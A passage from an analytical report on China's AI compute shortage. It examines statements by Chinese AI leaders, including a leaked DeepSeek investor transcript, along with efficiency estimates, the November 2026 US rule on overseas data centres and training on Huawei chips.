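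Later in the interview Ren said there was no need to worry about chips, because stacking and clustering them gave results that matched the state of the art. Schneider (2025), in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, pointed out that this seemed inconsistent with his earlier modesty. Schneider also noted that Huawei had reason to play down its abilities, since the US government might then see less harm in relaxing controls on chipmaking supplies. But Huawei also needed to reassure customers. In May the United States had warned that using Ascend chips could violate its export controls, and some Chinese companies had become nervous about buying them.

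In November Ren told participants in a student programming contest that he expected an oversupply of computing power, according to Caixin Global (2025). Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba were more worried about a shortage.

### Moonshot and DeepSeek qualify their own results

Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, on 6 November 2025, and reports soon put its training cost at $4.6 million, less than V3's. Yang Zhilin, the company's founder, answered questions about it on Reddit a few days later. As Lv (2025) reported in *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, he said that this was not an official number and that the cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments". Yang had little to gain from questioning a number that flattered his company.

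DeepSeek was more specific about what it lacked. It wrote in its December 2025 paper, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, that its new model knew less about the world than the leading proprietary models because it was trained with less compute. DeepSeek planned to fix this by scaling up pretraining. Because DeepSeek is the Chinese lab best known for efficiency, this is strong evidence that efficiency gains had not removed the need for more compute.

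The paper also found that the gap between open and proprietary models seemed to be widening. The open labs it listed, MiniMax, Moonshot, Qwen and Zhipu, were all Chinese. DeepSeek blamed the gap on open models' inefficient attention, too little compute for post-training and weak performance as agents, which carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

DeepSeek developed sparse attention to address the first problem. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. V3.2 adds a small component, the indexer, that quickly scores how relevant each earlier token is. The main model then attends only to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. At the end of a 128,000-token text, this cuts the number of tokens it must attend to by a factor of more than 60. The total reduction in work is smaller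 because the indexer still has to scan every earlier token.

DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model. It first trained the indexer to imitate the full attention scores and then trained the whole model on 944 billion tokens, about 6% of the amount used to pretrain V3. Test results hardly changed, so this was a real gain in efficiency.

But DeepSeek spent heavily on reinforcement learning. V3.2's post-training budget exceeded 10% of its pretraining cost, up from about 0.2% for V3. The period Amodei described, when reinforcement learning was inexpensive, was ending. DeepSeek found that performance kept improving with more reinforcement learning and expected a larger budget to improve it further.

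V3.2 also needed longer answers than Gemini 3.0 Pro, Google's leading model, to reach similar quality. DeepSeek's high-compute variant, V3.2-Speciale, nearly matched Gemini's rating on competitive programming problems (2701 against 2708), but it used 77,000 tokens where Gemini used 22,000. Longer answers can make a model expensive to run even if it was cheap to train, so DeepSeek limited the length of the standard version's answers, which somewhat reduced its performance.

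### The AGI-Next summit

On 10 January 2026 Tsinghua University and Zhipu brought several leading Chinese AI researchers together in Beijing for the AGI-Next summit. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Lin Junyang (Justin Lin) of Alibaba's Qwen, Tang Jie of Zhipu, Yao Shunyu of Tencent and Yang Zhilin all spoke, but nobody from DeepSeek came.

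A panel moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin called this a dangerous question because speakers at such events aren't supposed to pour cold water on everything. When pressed for a number, he said 20% and called even that very optimistic, according to the translations in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* and Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Liu quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent", and The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* also gives less than 20%.

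Lin's main reason was compute. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much as China. Luong's figures for single training runs differ by a factor of 33, which is within this range. Lin added that American companies put huge amounts of compute into research on next-generation models, whereas Qwen used most of its compute to serve customers.

This can make the gap in research compute larger than the gap in total compute. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of an American lab's compute and can spare 20% of it for research, while the American lab can spare 60%. The American lab then has 30 times as much compute for research.

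Lin also saw an advantage in scarcity. Rich labs waste GPUs on training things that turn out to be useless, he said, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and computing infrastructure together. He hoped the next step would be to design models and chips together. Alibaba had missed one chance to do this. In 2021 its chip team had asked him whether models would still be Transformers in three years, the time it takes to develop a chip. Lin wouldn't commit himself, which he now regretted because the answer had turned out to be yes.

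Qwen's team had also lacked the compute to test every idea on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it used one with 1.8 billion. Such small tests can miss ideas that, like the Transformer, help mainly at larger scale.

Yang Zhilin gave the most concrete example of an efficiency gain, the Muon optimizer, which Moonshot had used to train its trillion-parameter model Kimi K2. An optimizer is the rule for changing a model's parameters after each batch of training text. Muon reshapes each update so that a few directions don't dominate it. Yang said Muon doubled token efficiency, so the model could learn as much from half the text and about half the compute. Muon made training unstable at this size, and Moonshot solved that with QK-Clip, which holds down attention scores when they grow too large.

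A twofold gain is large for a single method, but offsetting a compute gap of 10 to 100 times would take between three and seven such gains, and American labs would have to fail to match them. Yang also presented Kimi Linear, which replaces much of the growing attention cache with a fixed-size summary. He reported that it was six to 10 times as fast and did better than full attention on long tasks.

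Tang Jie, the founder of a company that had just gone public, warned that the success of Chinese open models could give a false impression, because most American models are closed and the gap with the United States might still be widening. He offered no measurement, but DeepSeek had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier.

Tang accepted that scaling still worked but called it the dumbest way to make progress. He said a lab could spend one or two billion on more data and computation but get very little in return. He wanted labs to measure "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of investment. He was confident that a new approach would emerge in 2026.

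Yao Shunyu, who had recently joined Tencent from OpenAI, was more optimistic and thought a Chinese lead was quite likely. He said Chinese teams could quickly reproduce a proven idea and often improve on it with few GPUs. If compute became the bottleneck, he said, China would need a breakthrough in lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips. But he gave more weight to culture, saying that Chinese researchers preferred safe problems such as pretraining to uncertain ones such as long-term memory, and that too few people were willing to bet on a new paradigm. Asked which company was most likely to create the next paradigm, he named OpenAI.

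The shortage of risk-taking that Yao described may partly be a shortage of compute, since researchers need spare chips to test uncertain ideas.

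## May to December 2026: leaders attribute the gap to compute

### Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors

In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng spoke for about four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). DeepSeek has not confirmed it, and versions differ on how far behind Liang thought his company was. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports a lag of 12 to 18 months and a target of three to six months. In a full Chinese version, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文(完整版)*, Liang gives estimates from six months to two years within a single answer, then settles on one to two years. He first gives a target of six months, then three.

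Some indirect evidence suggests that the transcript is genuine. DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because online reports of Liang's comments frustrated him, according to unnamed sources cited in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The transcript also fits a profit figure DeepSeek had published, though a forger could have used that figure too. Liang said DeepSeek's prices recovered the cost of its hardware in ten months and that Nvidia chips lasted about five years, which implies revenue of about six times the cost. In February 2025, DeepSeek had reported a 545% profit margin, or revenue of about 6.5 times the cost, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

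The host asked the investors not to share numbers, especially the number of chips, so Liang may have been franker than in a public interview. He also had to justify how he would spend their money. The round raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang. He said he would gladly spend all of it on chips within six months if he could find enough at a reasonable price.

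### How Liang explained the gap

Liang said the main difference between DeepSeek and the leading American labs was resources. With fewer chips, DeepSeek's researchers ran fewer experiments and so learned less. He thought Chinese researchers were otherwise just as able, and he also attributed the differences in models and applications to compute.

He said the shortage arose because Chinese companies couldn't buy enough chips and because they invested less money. Alibaba planned to spend over $53 billion on AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. For DeepSeek, supply seems to have been the tighter limit. Liang said it would be a triumph for his purchasing department to spend even 20 billion yuan on chips that year.

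Liang put DeepSeek's computing power at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. SemiAnalysis's early 2025 estimate was much higher, at 50,000 Hopper chips, although it counted each weaker H20 as one chip. If Liang's figure is right, DeepSeek built V3 and R1 with far fewer chips than Amodei assumed, which makes the models better evidence of what a lab can do with few chips.

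Liang said DeepSeek set the size of its models by what it could afford to train. He said the largest American models had about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for Chinese ones. American labs don't publish these numbers, so his figure for their models is an outsider's estimate. He said training a model that large would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford it even with all the money it had raised.

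As a rule of thumb, training compute is proportional to the number of active parameters times the amount of training data. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 49 billion active parameters, so a model with 800 billion would need 16 times as much compute per token. If the training data grew in proportion to the model, the total would be about 270 times as much. Liang's next step was a smaller increase, to perhaps 150 billion active parameters, which would need about nine times V4's compute on the same assumption. He hoped to start training that model at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

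He saw no sign that scaling had stopped working. He told the investors that people in Silicon Valley who said it had reached its limit were talking about Silicon Valley, and that Chinese labs were still a long way from finding out whether scaling had a limit.

### What he did not blame on chips

Other remarks at the meeting suggest that compute doesn't explain every difference. Liang thought the next big advance would be continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning on the job as a new employee does, but nobody had found a method that worked. In the translation by The Low Down, a newsletter from Momentum Works, he said that this kind of free exploration needed ideas and very few chips, and compared it to a lucky dip. But in the Chinese transcript, he also said that building models and running experiments on their efficiency did need resources.

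He gave inconsistent explanations of the data gap. He first said DeepSeek couldn't afford as much high-quality labelled data as American labs, because labelling costs as much in China as in the US. Later he said the bottleneck was time, because American labs had started earlier, and had little to do with money or chips. He expected Chinese labs to largely solve the problem within a year.

Liang also thought DeepSeek had a lasting cost advantage, because American labs did not have to keep costs low and so never learned how. He valued low cost partly because it let DeepSeek train a larger model with the same chips.

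He worried more about losing DeepSeek's team than about compute. He said only the loss of the team could stop the company, and that other setbacks would at most delay it.

### One to two years behind with a twentieth of the compute

Liang said DeepSeek was one to two years behind the United States, with a twentieth of the compute. The ratio is believable, since it lies within Justin Lin's range of 10 to 100. But it doesn't mean that DeepSeek's methods are 20 times as efficient as American ones, because a lab that reaches a level later can use methods that didn't exist when the leader got there.

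Suppose algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year. This lies between the factor of 1.68 that Amodei's team estimated in 2020 and the fourfold rate he guessed in 2025. For a lag of 18 months:

saving from the lag: 3^1.5 ≈ 5.2

left to explain: 20 / 5.2 ≈ 3.8

On these assumptions, DeepSeek was about four times as efficient as a typical lab working at the same time. The result depends heavily on the lag and on the rate of progress:

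| Lag | Left to explain at 1.68-fold a year | At threefold a year | At fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 15 | 12 | 10 |
| 12 months | 12 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 18 months | 9.2 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 24 months | 7.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Liang made a similar point himself. He told the investors that being behind had one benefit, which was more time to find clever methods.

If he was comparing DeepSeek with American labs' compute in 2026, he overstated DeepSeek's achievement, because those labs had far fewer chips when they reached the level DeepSeek was now reaching. According to Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic of the newsletter Exponential View, in an article translated in Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), the United States had nearly eight times as much AI compute as China at the start of 2026, and China had about as much as the United States had two years earlier. American compute had therefore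 grown about eightfold in two years, or nearly fivefold in 18 months at that rate.

A twentieth of the 2026 compute is then about a quarter of what American labs had 18 months earlier. Methods would have improved fivefold over those 18 months, so ordinary progress could explain DeepSeek's whole result. With a lag of only six months, the same calculation leaves a factor of about seven unexplained. Judging DeepSeek's efficiency from Liang's claim therefore requires a reliable measure of the lag.

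His target of three to six months depended on having more chips as well as on efficiency. In the Chinese transcript, he hoped to reach it with "a fraction" of American compute instead of a twentieth. He thought DeepSeek might overtake American labs in a few chosen areas, but that overtaking them in every area was unrealistic while the compute gap remained so large.

### Azhar and Petrovic's estimate

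Azhar and Petrovic visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba, and all of them said they lacked compute. Azhar and Petrovic assumed that Chinese companies used about half their compute to serve customers, which left them roughly as much for training at the end of 2025 as American labs had in mid-2023. A standard scaling law would therefore put Chinese models at least two years behind, but the actual lag was six to eight months. They concluded that Chinese labs got four to seven times as much intelligence from each unit of compute as the law predicted.

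But they assume constant training efficiency in their baseline, so they credit Chinese labs with progress that every lab shared. If "four to seven times" refers to the compute needed to reach a given level, a lag of six to eight months accounts for roughly a factor of two, which leaves a Chinese advantage of two to four times. However, China divides its compute among many more labs than the United States does. The compute gap between individual labs is therefore probably larger than eightfold, which would make the Chinese labs' efficiency more impressive.

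### Measuring the lag in 2026

Most measures compare open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open models are Chinese, so this is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the two countries. Epoch AI's index of model capability shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found a lag of 3.4 months in mid-2026, down from almost 10 months for DeepSeek-V3. The shortest lag it found was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

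*How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions labs can't see in advance. Labs may prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more accurate.

Liang's estimate of one to two years is longer than any of these. He may have been thinking of models that the public couldn't use. He told investors that DeepSeek would still be well behind one large, unreleased model and couldn't match that model at its current size. Measures of public models don't capture such a gap. His listeners had just invested in DeepSeek, so he had little reason to exaggerate its lag, except to explain why it needed so many chips.

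### Distillation or shared methods

Distillation could explain much of the efficiency that remains unexplained. It lets a lab benefit from a rival's compute, which isn't counted in the lab's own total. Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes a tenfold gap several times smaller, an effect about the right size to explain a two- to fourfold advantage. It would also help explain why Chinese labs follow closely without taking the lead.

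Azhar and Petrovic give more credit to shared methods, based on their conversations at the labs. DeepSeek's compressed attention spread to models from Moonshot, Zhipu and Ant Group within about a year or two. Several labs said they adopted only changes that improved efficiency by at least 20%. Eight such changes would together raise efficiency more than fourfold. But American labs can use the published methods too.

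Liang said half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, a laborious alternative to copying a rival's outputs. This doesn't rule out some distillation. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese labs. The crackdown might have shown how much the labs depended on distillation, but it coincided with new limits on their compute, so it will be hard to separate the two effects.

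### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

On 16 November 2026 the US government announced that data centres outside the United States would need a licence to supply Chinese companies with significant computing power from advanced American chips. The rule took effect three days later. According to Kok and colleagues, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected before the rule that the overseas compute available to Chinese companies would grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

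Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call on 18 November that the next generations of its Hunyuan model might take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. The next day Eddie Wu said Alibaba might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres. In the remarks that Kok and colleagues report, neither man suggested that better algorithms would make up for the loss.

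Efficiency gains might make up for some of the loss of overseas compute. If overseas centres supplied 30% of Chinese companies' compute, and efficiency triples every year, four months of progress would offset losing all of them. But American labs would make the same progress, so the gap would still widen. Chinese labs would also lose the growth they had expected for 2027.

Startups have more to lose than Tencent and Alibaba, which own large data centres in China. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable because they would have to rent compute from their rivals. He expected Chinese companies to develop and release new models much more slowly, and said the slowdown would probably get worse in the coming months.

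DeepSeek was already rationing access to its service. In November, users without paid accounts reported daily limits and said the service cut off long conversations, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026).

### MiniMax scores its own model 50 out of 100

At an event in Shanghai on 6 December, MiniMax founder Yan Junjie gave his company's new M4 model 50 points out of 100. He said limited computing power had been the biggest constraint, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. He also said M4's overall efficiency had risen 55-fold in two months.

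The two statements are compatible if the 55-fold gain was mostly in inference. Yan credited sparse attention, which uses only about 0.2% of the data, and a system that uses solid-state drives directly in the computation. Both mainly help a model process long texts. If sparse attention alone produced the gain, then attention must have made up about 98% of the earlier cost:

1 / (0.016 + 0.984 × 0.002) ≈ 55

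That is possible only for very long texts, unless the drives and other changes contributed a lot. Yan did not say what he had measured. A 55-fold gain in training efficiency would take more than three and a half years if efficiency tripled every year, and a lab that had achieved it would be unlikely to complain that compute had held its model back.

Yan's low score is unusual at a product launch, but blaming compute was also convenient because it implied to shareholders that MiniMax's researchers were not at fault. He promised that a stronger version of M4 would follow soon.

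### Training on Huawei chips

Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap depends on their quality, their software and the number that Huawei and others can make. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025), Epoch AI judged that defects and a small supply split among many companies made large-scale training on Huawei chips much harder, though not impossible.

Several companies have since trained models on Chinese chips. China Telecom trained Xing4.1-Preview, which has about 17 billion active parameters, entirely on 8,192 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, according to Chi and Xu. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei changed the model's design to suit the chip and increased training speed by 15–30%. The delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. These runs show that the hardware and software work at scale, but not that the resulting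 models are competitive. Xing4.1-Preview has about a third as many active parameters as the larger of DeepSeek's V4 models.

Liang had told investors in May that software would soon stop being an obstacle. DeepSeek was using TileLang, a programming language that makes it easier to move a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, and he estimated the loss of speed at only 1–2%. He thought a Huawei system could do everything Nvidia's GB300 could, but it took four Ascend 950s to match one GB300, and they arrived two years after it.

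Huawei had offered DeepSeek about 16,000 Ascend 950s, which Liang considered equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia chips. He said that was enough to train a current-generation model but not a next-generation one. According to the unconfirmed transcript, he added that DeepSeek could also buy some "noncompliant" chips, and that it was buying Huawei's chips mainly to help develop the software for them.

By late November SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity, and DeepSeek faced a wait of more than a year for the latest chips, according to Kok and colleagues. Liang expected limited production to remain a bottleneck through 2028, but probably not in five years' time.
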